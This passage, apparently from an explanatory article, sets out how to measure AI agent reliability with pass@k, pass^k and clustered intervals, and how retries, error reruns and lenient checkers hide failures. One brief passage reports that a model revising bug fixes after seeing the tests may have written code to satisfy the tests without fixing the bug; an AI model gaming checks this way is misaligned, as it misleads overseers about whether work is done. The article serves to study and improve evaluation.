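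Schaeffer and colleagues explain why such tasks matter so much. On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, $k$. If success rates follow a beta distribution, the average of this chance over all tasks shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, because a few nearly impossible tasks account for most of the remaining failures. Predicting the result of 1,000 attempts therefore requires knowing how many tasks have success rates near 0.1%, and a test with ten runs per task can't distinguish those from impossible ones.

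Kazdan and colleagues nevertheless predict pass@k for more attempts than they ran. They find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts of successes most likely and put them into the formula. Their method was at least as accurate as the older ones in every comparison against 10,000 real attempts per problem. It is less clear which curve to use. Schaeffer and colleagues got good fits only after adding a third parameter, a ceiling on the success rate, because some of their models' success rates never exceeded 1% or 10% on any problem. Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, found that a ceiling didn't improve predictions.

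### Why a per-task rate can't be converted back

Suppose a company publishes only that 85.4% of tasks succeed within three attempts. This is true of the example product. It is also true of a second product whose tasks are all equally difficult, with a success rate of 47.4% on each attempt:

| | Example product | Product with equal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts that succeed | 78.0% | 47.4% |
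| pass@3 | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| pass^3 | 68.6% | 10.6% |
| pass@10 | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Average attempts per task, with a limit of three | 1.38 | 1.80 |

The second product fails on more than half of first attempts, compared with 22% for the first product. But if users try up to ten times, the second product solves more tasks, because none of its tasks are especially hard. A buyer can't tell from the published figure which of the two products they are getting.

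If a share $F$ of tasks remains unsolved after $k$ independent attempts, the per-attempt failure rate must lie between $F$ and $F^{1/k}$. It equals $F$ when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, because retries then make no difference. It equals $F^{1/k}$ when all tasks are equally difficult. For a pass@3 of 85.4%, the range is 14.6% to 52.7%. If a product solves 99% of tasks within five attempts, its first attempts could fail between 1% and 40% of the time.

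The average number of attempts per task narrows the range of possible rates. If the product allows only one retry and the checker makes no mistakes, the average gives the exact rate, so 1.22 attempts per task means that 22% of first attempts failed. With more retries, different patterns of failure can produce the same average.

### Coverage and the checker it presumes

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how many more problems the models of the time could solve with repeated attempts. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, which equals pass@k averaged over problems. They drew 10,000 samples per problem for most of their mathematics and programming tests.

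Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising with more attempts, even for very weak models. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports that an agent has to fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. But none of the Pythia models solved any problem from a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

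The SWE-bench figures also show how large an error the averaging mistake can cause. Putting 15.9% into the formula predicts that five attempts will solve 57.9% of the bugs, but even 250 attempts solved slightly fewer than that.

Coverage only measures whether any of the samples is correct. Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of $k$ samples. For bug fixes and formal proofs, software can come close to that by running the tests or checking the proof. Ordinary mathematics problems have no such tool, so Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and using a reward model, which is trained to score answers. A vote can't find a correct answer that appears in only 1% of samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems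 for which these methods chose a correct answer rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

Chen and colleagues had found a similar gap with a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt. When it generated 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the unit tests for 77.5% of problems. The sample with the highest average token probability was correct for only 44.5%.

In the example product, software that generated three answers and showed one at random would be right 78% of the time. At least two of the three answers are correct on 80% of tasks, so a majority vote would do only slightly better than picking at random. Reaching 85.4% would require a checker that can recognise a correct answer even when the other two are wrong.

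Automatic graders make mistakes, which can distort coverage. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 35 of the 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that were supposed to be correct. In a set of grade-school math problems, the only one on which all 10,000 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's attempts were marked wrong had an incorrect answer in the key.

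### The case for average accuracy

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k, mainly because it is noisy when there are few runs. The ranking then changes from one test to the next. The paper recommends average accuracy, the share of runs that succeed, with an interval showing its uncertainty.

Their method is Bayesian, which means that it starts from an assumption about each task's success rate and updates it with the results. The starting assumption is that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate for a task is

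$$m = \frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

The model's score is the average of $m$ over all $M$ tasks, and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{tasks}}\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}$$

If every task has the same number of runs, this score ranks models in the same order as plain average accuracy. The method adds a rule for close results. Evaluators divide the difference between two models' scores by $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$. A result of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the order is right, and they should treat any lower result as a tie.

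Hariri and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics, with 80 runs per problem. On two of the four problem sets, the ranking by average accuracy reached its final order after about 44 runs on one and 27 on the other, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. Their method can also handle grades other than right and wrong, such as partial credit or a penalty for confident wrong answers.

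The comparison favors average accuracy, because the "final order" that both measures had to reach was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs. In a simulation with known success rates, the correct order was also based on average rates. These tests show that average accuracy is a quicker way than pass@k to find which model has the higher average accuracy. That is useful to know, and pass@k is noisy, but it can also rank models differently because it measures something other than average accuracy.

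Their score also needs care when someone wants a failure rate and not just a ranking, because its starting assumption pulls every estimate towards 50%, strongly so when there are few runs. With three runs per task, the example product would score about 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly one point either way, although its true success rate is 78%. Hariri and colleagues show how to convert the uncertainty back to the scale of the plain average, which here gives 78%, give or take about 2 points. That is the figure to report. Both intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of runs. As Hariri and colleagues acknowledge, they can't correct for a benchmark whose tasks differ from the ones users bring.

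Average accuracy is the right measure for a product that shows one answer to each request. If users can retry and have a good way to check the results, choosing by average accuracy can lead to the wrong model. Of the two products with the same pass@3, the one that succeeds in 78% of first attempts has the higher average accuracy. But a team whose software runs reliable tests and allows ten attempts would have 70 unsolved tasks in every 1,000 with that product, and about two with the other.

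## Running repeated attempts before release

Product logs rarely contain the fixed number of independent runs per task that the formulas for pass@k and pass^k need. A team can produce those runs before release by testing the product on a sample of the tasks that users bring:

1. Set up the system as users will get it, with the same model version, temperature, tools, time limits and automatic retries.
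2. Reset the environment before each attempt.
3. Run every task the same number of times.
4. Save every result, including crashes, timeouts and empty answers.
5. Grade the first output of each run separately from the final result.
6. Calculate the failure rate with an interval that treats all runs of one task as a cluster.

A model's score depends on its setup, including its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested the coding model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds. It fixed 63.5% of the bugs in one and 34.9% in the other. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, fixed 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0, so a team that lowers the temperature to get steadier test results may not be measuring how the released product will perform.

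The model can also change during a test. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's endpoints silently switched to a newer model during its experiments. A change in the model name returned by the service revealed the switch, and the paper excludes the later runs from its results.

An agent that half-fixes a bug leaves edited files behind, and without a reset the next attempt would start from them. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) avoided this in *Beyond pass@1* by giving every run a fresh copy of the task's files. Databases, saved memories and cached answers also need to be reset between attempts.

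Each separate run of a task counts as a first attempt. But a product that retries automatically can produce several outputs within one run, and its final result shows only the failure rate per task (14.6% instead of 22% for the example product with two retries).

### How much single runs differ

Most published agent scores come from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues tested how far such scores can be trusted, using three open models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with automated tests, for a total of 60,000 runs.

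The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't prevent this: Devstral-2 still scored anywhere from 60.6% to 66.6% in the scaffold that suited it better. An announced improvement of two or three points could therefore be luck if it rests on one run of each version.

Small differences in wording can lead to different outcomes. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework. One run then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file, and put its fix in the wrong place. The other wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

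Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times, choosing the number of runs by a power calculation, and reporting pass@k and pass^k next to the average. The power calculation gives the number of runs of the whole benchmark that each of two agents needs:

$$\text{runs} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between single-run scores and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the agents. The factor of 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The median $s$ in their data was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

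These numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. The standard deviation is larger with fewer tasks, so a team with 50 similar tasks would need about 90 runs to detect the same 2-point difference. The models tested were also much weaker than current ones, but scores are still noisy. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's score of 87.4% has a margin of error of 1.8 points.

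### Intervals that allow for repeated tasks

Ten runs of one task tell an evaluator less than single runs of ten different tasks. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, describe this with a two-level model. Each task has its own success probability, drawn from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each run of the task succeeds with that probability. With $n$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

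$$\text{Var} = \frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The left term is the chance variation between individual runs, which shrinks with more runs or more tasks. The right term is the chance variation from the choice of test tasks, which shrinks only with more tasks.

For the example product, $\mu$ is 0.78 and $\sigma$ is 0.34, so the variance is $0.056/nk + 0.116/n$. If a team runs 100 of the product's tasks ten times each, the standard error is 3.5 points and the 95% interval is 6.8 points either way. Someone who treated the 1,000 runs as independent would report an interval of 2.6 points either way.

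The correct interval extends either side of the average success rate by 1.96 times the standard deviation of the per-task success rates, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Zhang and colleagues instead use the variance of those rates as $\sigma^2$ in their formula, which counts some of the random variation between runs twice. This makes the interval slightly too wide, by about 5% for the example product with three runs per task. Tasks from the same source, such as bugs in one program, should form one cluster. Inspect, the testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can compute clustered standard errors, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. The interval is unreliable with only a few dozen tasks or when nearly every run succeeds, and failures too rare for an ordinary test need other methods.

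The formula also helps catch broken runs. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from four open models on four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,187 questions, the best and worst single runs of Llama 3.1 8B were 10 points apart. All the runs used the same questions, so only chance should separate them, and by the formula, chance would produce a gap of only about 1 point. Two of the other models had gaps of 1.3 and 1.5 points, about what the formula predicts for them. Something other than chance probably affected some of the Llama runs. A team that sees a spread like this should look for errors in its test before averaging the runs.

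### More tasks or more runs per task

Suppose the team can afford 1,000 runs of the example product:

| Tasks | Runs per task | 95% interval for the success rate | Largest k for pass@k and pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | ±2.6 points | 1 |
| 500 | 2 | ±3.3 points | 2 |
| 200 | 5 | ±4.9 points | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | ±6.8 points | 10 |

A team that only needs the average failure rate should run as many different tasks as possible, once each. But single runs can't show whether the product fails occasionally on every task or always on the same ones. A team that wants pass^5 needs at least five runs per task and should spend the rest of its budget on more tasks.

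New tasks also cost money, because someone has to write them, work out the right answer and build the test environment. If preparing a task costs $c$ times as much as one run, the number of runs per task that gives the narrowest interval for a fixed budget is

$$k = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

For the example product, the fraction is about 0.48. If a task costs 20 times as much as a run, about three runs per task is best.

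More runs help most when a team compares two versions of a product on the same tasks. The team can subtract one version's success rate from the other's on each task, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) estimates that ignoring this pairing would have made the uncertainty intervals in a set of mathematics tests about 1.4 times as wide.

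Run-to-run luck is the only uncertainty that matters if the team is making a claim about the bugs it tested, but a claim about similar bugs in general also depends on which bugs were in the test. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% over ten runs on 500 bugs in one scaffold. That average is accurate to about 0.9 points for those 500 bugs, but only to about 3 points for bugs of the same kind in general, by Zhang and colleagues' formula.

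A claim about the model itself requires testing in enough scaffolds, because more tasks or runs can't make up for having too few. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks with a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model in a particular scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the model rankings' scores by at most about 0.1. A team that ships one model in one scaffold can ignore this problem if it doesn't claim that its results hold elsewhere.

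### Longer tasks

A test made of short tasks will probably understate the failure rate on long ones. Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, sorted by how long a person would need. They ran ten open models on each task three times, in two scaffolds, and completed 23,392 runs. In the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was:

| Time a person would need | Success per attempt |
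|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| More than 2 hours | 52.1% |

Short tasks also gave a poor idea of which model to choose. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks and Llama 3.3 70B on 74.7%, but on the longest tasks Qwen3 30B succeeded on 34.3% and Llama 3.3 70B on 54.5%.

The effect depended heavily on the kind of work. On a scale that gives partial credit, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some documents that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes took an agent only four to eight tool calls, so the number of steps an agent needs is probably a better measure of length than human time. The test may also have caused part of the decline, because it stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, and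 long tasks are more likely to reach that limit.

The paper's evidence on consistency, its subject, is weaker. The paper defines its "reliability decay curve" as pass^k but plots ordinary success rates. Given only those averages, pass^3 could be anywhere from 44% to 76% on the shortest tasks and from 14% to 52% on the longest.

Khanal and colleagues also calculate a "variance amplification factor", which they interpret as a change in run-to-run variability. But they calculate it from the variance across tasks, and most of the factor follows from the success rates. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 94% of shorter tasks and 83% of longer ones. Those rates alone would give a factor of about 2.4, compared with the reported 2.6. A team can measure consistency directly by calculating pass^k separately for each task length.

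### When the test software hides failures

Everything so far assumes that the saved results include all the failures. But test software can treat some failures as technical errors and rerun those attempts, which removes the failures before anyone calculates a score.

Inspect has an optional setting that retries cases after an error. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the setting stores the original errors but scores only the final attempt. The institute warns that if a bug in the agent appears only on certain inputs, those inputs get extra chances to succeed. It recommends checking whether the retried cases have different results from the rest.

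If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and ends in an error with probability $e$, rerunning it until there is no error raises the measured success rate from $p$ to $p/(1-e)$. If half of the example product's failures were crashes, its measured success rate on hard tasks would rise from 10% to 18%, and its measured overall failure rate would fall from 22% to about 18%, even though the product had not improved.

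Other tools keep less of a record of failed attempts. Mistral's *Retry failed records* describes a function that reruns only the records with errors and writes the new results into the original run. The developer can change the code first, in which case one score combines results from two versions of the test. LangChain's *evaluate with retry* suggests using a setting that keeps failed runs out of the log and then rerunning those examples. Both guides are meant for temporary problems such as rate limits, and it would be wasteful to repeat 500 calls because five failed. But the software can't distinguish errors caused by a busy server from errors caused by the agent.

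A model's malformed output is easy to misclassify as a technical error, because that is what the log shows if the test program crashes while reading it. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect's built-in graders avoid this by marking an answer as incorrect if it is empty or lacks the required format, and recording the reason.

Dropping failed attempts can distort a score even more than rerunning them. Mirzaei tested a method in which a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and then picks the best. The server rejected prompts that were too long, so 151 requests failed, mostly on hard problems with long solutions. In one test, a small model giving a single answer to each problem scored 67.9% on the 78 problems that remained, but 47.3% on all 150. Mirzaei noticed the pattern, allowed longer prompts and completed the missing cases.

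Khanal and colleagues had a similar problem in a trial run. The free daily quotas for three models ran out after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated the models' success rates by up to 15%. They replaced these models and now recommend publishing the completion rate, the share of planned runs that finished without an infrastructure error.

Timeouts are harder to classify. LatticeFlow's *Python Scorers* advises against scoring an endpoint timeout as zero, because a timeout doesn't show whether the model was right. That is reasonable if the server never responded. But if the model was still writing when time ran out, and users would face the same limit, the attempt failed. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, one model used up its token limit in 22–29% of cases in an early run, and the researchers scored those as zero.

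Generous time limits make the question less important. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a 2026 benchmark for agents that work in a command line, allows eight hours for each task, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time.

### Why restarted answers come out shorter

Even an interruption unrelated to the model can bias the results if the software restarts the answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes this problem in training, where the company's models generate huge numbers of answers on computers that can fail or switch to more urgent work at any moment. The paper calls regenerating unfinished answers from scratch "mathematically incorrect" because short answers are more likely to survive an interruption.

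Suppose a model answers a prompt in 10 seconds half the time and in 60 seconds the other half, and interruptions arrive at random, once a minute on average. An answer that takes $t$ seconds finishes without interruption with probability $e^{-t/60}$, which is 85% for the short answers and 37% for the long ones. If the software restarts every interrupted answer until one finishes, the share of long answers falls from 50% to

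$$\frac{0.37}{0.37+0.85} \approx 30\%$$

The effect on the measured success rate can go either way. If long answers are right 80% of the time and short ones 40%, the measured rate falls from 60% to 52%. If long answers are mostly cases where the model got stuck, so that they are right 40% of the time and short ones 80%, the measured rate rises from 60% to 68%.

DeepSeek's solution is to save each token as soon as the model produces it. After an interruption, the model continues from the saved text, so the length of the answer doesn't affect its chance of being kept. The paper also mentions restarting with the same random seed to get the same answer again. This takes more compute and works only if the calculations are exactly repeatable, which they usually aren't on a busy server.

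DeepSeek was writing about training, but Piotr Grabowski tested what the same mistake would do to a set of results. In *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, he describes having DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100,000 texts, each a one-line poem, a haiku, a limerick or a chapter of a novel. He then simulated random interruptions that hit 10% of requests, and replaced each interrupted text with another until one finished.

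| | No interruptions | Interruptions and restarts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 73.5 | 59.4 | −19.2% |
| Texts of at least 600 words | 2,904 | 1,961 | −32.5% |
| Novel chapters | 11,499 | 8,919 | −22.4% |

Haikus took 2.4 seconds on average and failed 7.4% of the time, while chapters took 11.5 seconds and failed 31% of the time. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but its prompt was designed to produce texts of very different lengths, so most prompts would show a smaller effect. Grabowski also didn't measure correctness. He suspects that in a real benchmark, restarts could raise scores by giving a model that was stuck in a loop another attempt.

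A time limit on each request can have a stronger effect than random interruptions. UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* describes a setting in Inspect that abandons any request that takes longer than a chosen time and tries again. The software keeps sampling until an answer arrives within the limit or the retries run out, so slower answers are never recorded.

### Which errors to rerun

An evaluator should rerun an attempt only if the error came from outside the product and was equally likely whatever the task and whatever the model wrote. In practice:

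| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| A rate limit or outage blocked the request before the model wrote anything | Rerun |
| The test environment failed to start for reasons unrelated to the task | Rerun |
| The server or connection failed during an answer | Resume from the saved text; if that is impossible, report the score with and without a rerun |
| The grader crashed | Grade the saved output again |
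| The agent crashed, got stuck, gave a malformed or empty answer, or exceeded a limit that users also face | Count as a failure |
| The attempt exceeded a limit that exists only in the test | Raise the limit and rerun all attempts |
| The test code had a bug | Fix it and rerun every attempt it could have affected, including successful ones |

Rerunning only the attempts that exceeded a limit would bring back the length bias, because the short answers would stay while the long ones were replaced by new attempts. The team should write down its rules before it sees any scores, or it will be tempted to look for technical excuses only among the failures.

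The team should report how many attempts it planned, how many had errors and of what kind, and how many it reran. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 760 succeed, 200 fail and 40 hit a server error, and that 30 of those 40 succeed when rerun. The success rate is 79% with the reruns and 76% if the errors count as failures. Publishing both rates lets readers see how much the result depends on the reruns.

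*Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) is a good example of disclosure. Two runs in one of its timing tests failed the researchers' checks. They kept both failures and their durations in the record, based the main result on the sets of runs that were complete from the start, and used replacement runs only in a separate analysis. Sometimes outside problems cause so many attempts to fail that the rest can't support a score. DeepSeek left some competitors' benchmark results blank and explained in its paper that their services had been too busy to answer.

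## Testing whether retries favour hidden failures

A retry can turn a visible failure into a correct result or a hidden failure. To find out how often each happens, a team needs to know the model's success rate on the retried tasks and the checker's false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs it accepts.

### How often an accepted answer is wrong

Suppose the model is correct with probability $p$ and the checker accepts every correct output, but also accepts a wrong one with probability $b$. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability $p$, wrong but accepted with probability $(1-p)b$, and wrong and rejected with probability $(1-p)(1-b)$. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

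$$\frac{(1-p)b}{p+(1-p)b}$$

This share is easy to confuse with $b$. A checker with a $b$ of 20% catches four out of five wrong answers. On the example product's easy tasks, only 1% of the answers it accepts are wrong, but on the hard tasks 64% are, because it receives nine wrong answers for every correct one.

If all tasks are equally hard, the share stays the same however many retries the product allows. The checker sees attempt $r$ only if it rejected all the earlier ones, which happens with probability $\rho^{r-1}$, where $\rho=(1-p)(1-b)$. This factor applies equally to correct and wrong answers, so it cancels out:

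$$\frac{(1-p)b\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{k-1})}{\big(p+(1-p)b\big)(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{k-1})}=\frac{(1-p)b}{p+(1-p)b}$$

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this for a limited number of retries, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives it for retrying until the checker accepts something. Both derivations assume that every attempt is a fresh draw and that the checker applies the same rule each time.

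Retrying alone therefore doesn't make an accepted answer less trustworthy, but it does produce more accepted answers, some of which are wrong. If each of 1,000 tasks had a 78% chance of success and $b$ were 20%, a single attempt would give 780 correct results, 44 hidden failures and 176 tasks with no accepted answer. Allowing three attempts would give 941 correct results, 53 hidden failures and about 5 tasks with no accepted answer. Most teams would accept nine more hidden failures in exchange for 161 more correct results.

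If the checker accepts a correct output only with probability $a$, the wrong share becomes

$$\frac{(1-p)b}{ap+(1-p)b}$$

so false rejections make the accepted answers less reliable. They don't cancel the benefit of a much lower $b$, though. The strict checker in *AgentProofBench* rejected more correct outcomes than the lenient one, but at its rates only 29% of the answers it accepted on the example product's hard tasks would be wrong, compared with 74% for the lenient checker.

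Software tests can reject correct work by checking for details that the task never specified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged tasks whose tests seemed to do this in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bug reports. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions solved a flagged task and 88% solved an unflagged one. The gap was more than 50 points at every level of difficulty. $a$ is therefore probably below 100% on flagged tasks, though the gap doesn't prove that the rejected fixes were correct.

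### What unequal difficulty does

The result changes when some tasks are harder than others, because the hard ones make up a growing share of the tasks left to retry. The table below shows the example product over three attempts with a $b$ of 20%, assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer and that users retry after every rejection.

| Attempt | Easy tasks tried | Hard tasks tried | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted |
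|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 200 | 780 | 44 | 176 | 5.3% |
| Second | 32 | 144 | 44.8 | 26.2 | 105.0 | 36.9% |
| Third | 1.3 | 103.7 | 11.6 | 18.7 | 74.7 | 61.7% |

The model and the checker are the same in every row. The wrong share rises only because hard tasks make up 20% of first attempts, 82% of second attempts and 99% of third attempts.

The totals per 1,000 tasks are:

| Attempts allowed | Correct results | Hidden failures | Unresolved tasks |
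|---|---|---|---|
| One | 780 | 44 | 176 |
| Two | 825 | 70 | 105 |
| Three | 836 | 89 | 75 |

Two retries resolve 101 tasks, 56 with a correct result and 45 with a hidden failure. The per-task failure rate falls from 22% to 16.4%, but hidden failures grow from a fifth of all failed tasks to more than half. A dashboard that counts only unresolved tasks would show the failure rate falling from 17.6% to 7.5%.

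Whether the retries are worthwhile depends on how much harm a hidden failure does. Suppose it does $c$ times as much harm as a correct result does good, and an unresolved task counts as zero. The second attempt adds 44.8 correct results and 26.2 hidden failures, so it is worthwhile if $c$ is below 1.7. The third attempt is worthwhile only if $c$ is below 0.62. A third attempt makes sense for a user who wants ideas for a slogan, because a bad suggestion does almost no harm, but it probably doesn't for code that calculates invoices.

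These figures assume that $b$ is the same for easy and hard tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as checkers of one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They found no clear relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers the checkers rejected, so a constant $b$ is a reasonable starting point. But the checkers rejected more of the correct answers to hard problems, which would make the later rows of the table worse. Iyengar found that an AI judge of bug fixes was more lenient on easy bugs, which would have the opposite effect. If $b$ were only 10% on the example product's hard tasks, 47% of the accepted answers to them would be wrong, not 64%.

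### Retrying until the unit tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks whose unit tests miss many errors, along with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions to which other researchers had added far more tests. They used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the standard of correctness. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false positive, or hidden failure.

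One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to whole numbers, so 2.5 would become 2. The original tests didn't reveal this error because they contained only whole numbers.

The researchers collected at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They drew 1,000 from Command Light, a weak model that often produced nothing that passed even the original tests. After removing tasks with faulty or inconsistent tests, they had 150 tasks from HumanEval+ and 321 from MBPP+.

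Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For many of these models, the share was so large that even with unlimited retries they couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

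Stroebl and colleagues then looked for the best limit on the number of attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a task with no passing program earned 0, and the penalty for a false positive was set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. They shuffled each model's 200 samples per task 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every limit. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though computing time carried no penalty. When the penalty for a false positive was high enough, the best limit was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all.

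Their explanation is the one in the table above. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model, and the hard ones remained after a few attempts. Their mathematical model has the same structure as the example product. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, they put 58% of tasks in an easy group with 87% success per attempt and 42% in a hard group with 13%, and set $b$ at 25%. With those values, wrong programs would make up 16% of those accepted on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

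Not every model fitted the pattern. The share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families. With those two families, many more attempts were worthwhile, especially when false positives did little harm. The researchers found no explanation for the difference. Because models vary, a team can't simply adopt a limit of five attempts from this study.

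In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to follow rules about variable names, comments and the length of lines and functions. False positives broke these rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and every measure. Code that passes its tests but ignores style instructions may deserve a closer look, although hard tasks could cause both the errors and the messy style.

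### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is different from $b$ and can move in the opposite direction. Iyengar reanalysed their HumanEval+ data and found that $b$ rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The original tests usually caught the weak model's mistakes but often missed the strong model's, which were less obvious. Zhou and colleagues found that AI checkers also missed more of the errors that stronger models made.

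A stronger model can still be the safer choice because it makes fewer errors. If it is right 90% of the time and $b$ is 31%, then 3% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and $b$ is 1.5%, then 12% of its accepted answers are wrong. But a team that upgrades its model can't assume that the old $b$ still applies. With checkers that give scores, adjusting the pass mark for each model may fix the problem, but a test suite has no pass mark to adjust. Iyengar found that the stronger of two models got more wrong answers past a fixed pass mark with 16 of 19 reward models. When he set the mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19.

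All the models in Stroebl and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined much stronger systems, the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, some of which used models from late 2025. They wrote stricter tests for about half of the benchmark's 500 bugs by looking for code that the original tests never ran and creating plausible but wrong fixes that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes that had passed the original ones, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

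That agent's results also give an estimate of $b$. If the stricter tests are right, the agent submitted 189 wrong fixes, and the original tests accepted 83 of them, or 44%. An earlier set of stricter tests lowered the same agent's score by only 1 point, so the estimate depends heavily on which stricter tests are used. One of Yu and colleagues' new tests rejected 25 fixes that failed when a database password was a number instead of text. Developers would disagree about whether that is a bug, since some would say that nobody uses a number there.

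*SWE-ABS* is about single submissions, so it doesn't show what happens after a retry. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) does. A model wrote a fix for each bug, and tests that a model had also written served as the checker. When a fix failed, the model saw the tests and revised it. Hidden tests written by the project's developers then showed which of the accepted fixes were wrong:

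| Accepted | Fixes | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 229 | 50 | 22% |
| After revision | 22 | 14 | 64% |

The sample is small, and the 64% could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 80%, but even 43% is far above 22%. The cause is less clear than in the example product. The bugs that needed a revision were probably harder, but the model had also seen the tests and may have written code to satisfy them without fixing the bug. GPT-4o showed a similar increase.

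### Better checkers and combinations of checkers

The obvious reply to Stroebl and colleagues is to improve the checker. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that checks bug fixes, rewarding it for correct judgements. The model rejected 87.4% of wrong fixes, compared with 73.0% for an earlier version trained only on examples. It also accepted more of the correct fixes, so it hadn't just become stricter.

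In other words, $b$ fell from 27% to 12.6%. Per 1,000 tasks in the example product with three attempts, that change would reduce hidden failures from 113 to 60, raise correct results from 831 to 843, and raise unresolved tasks from 57 to 97. A team that judged the new checker by unresolved tasks would think the checker had made the product worse.

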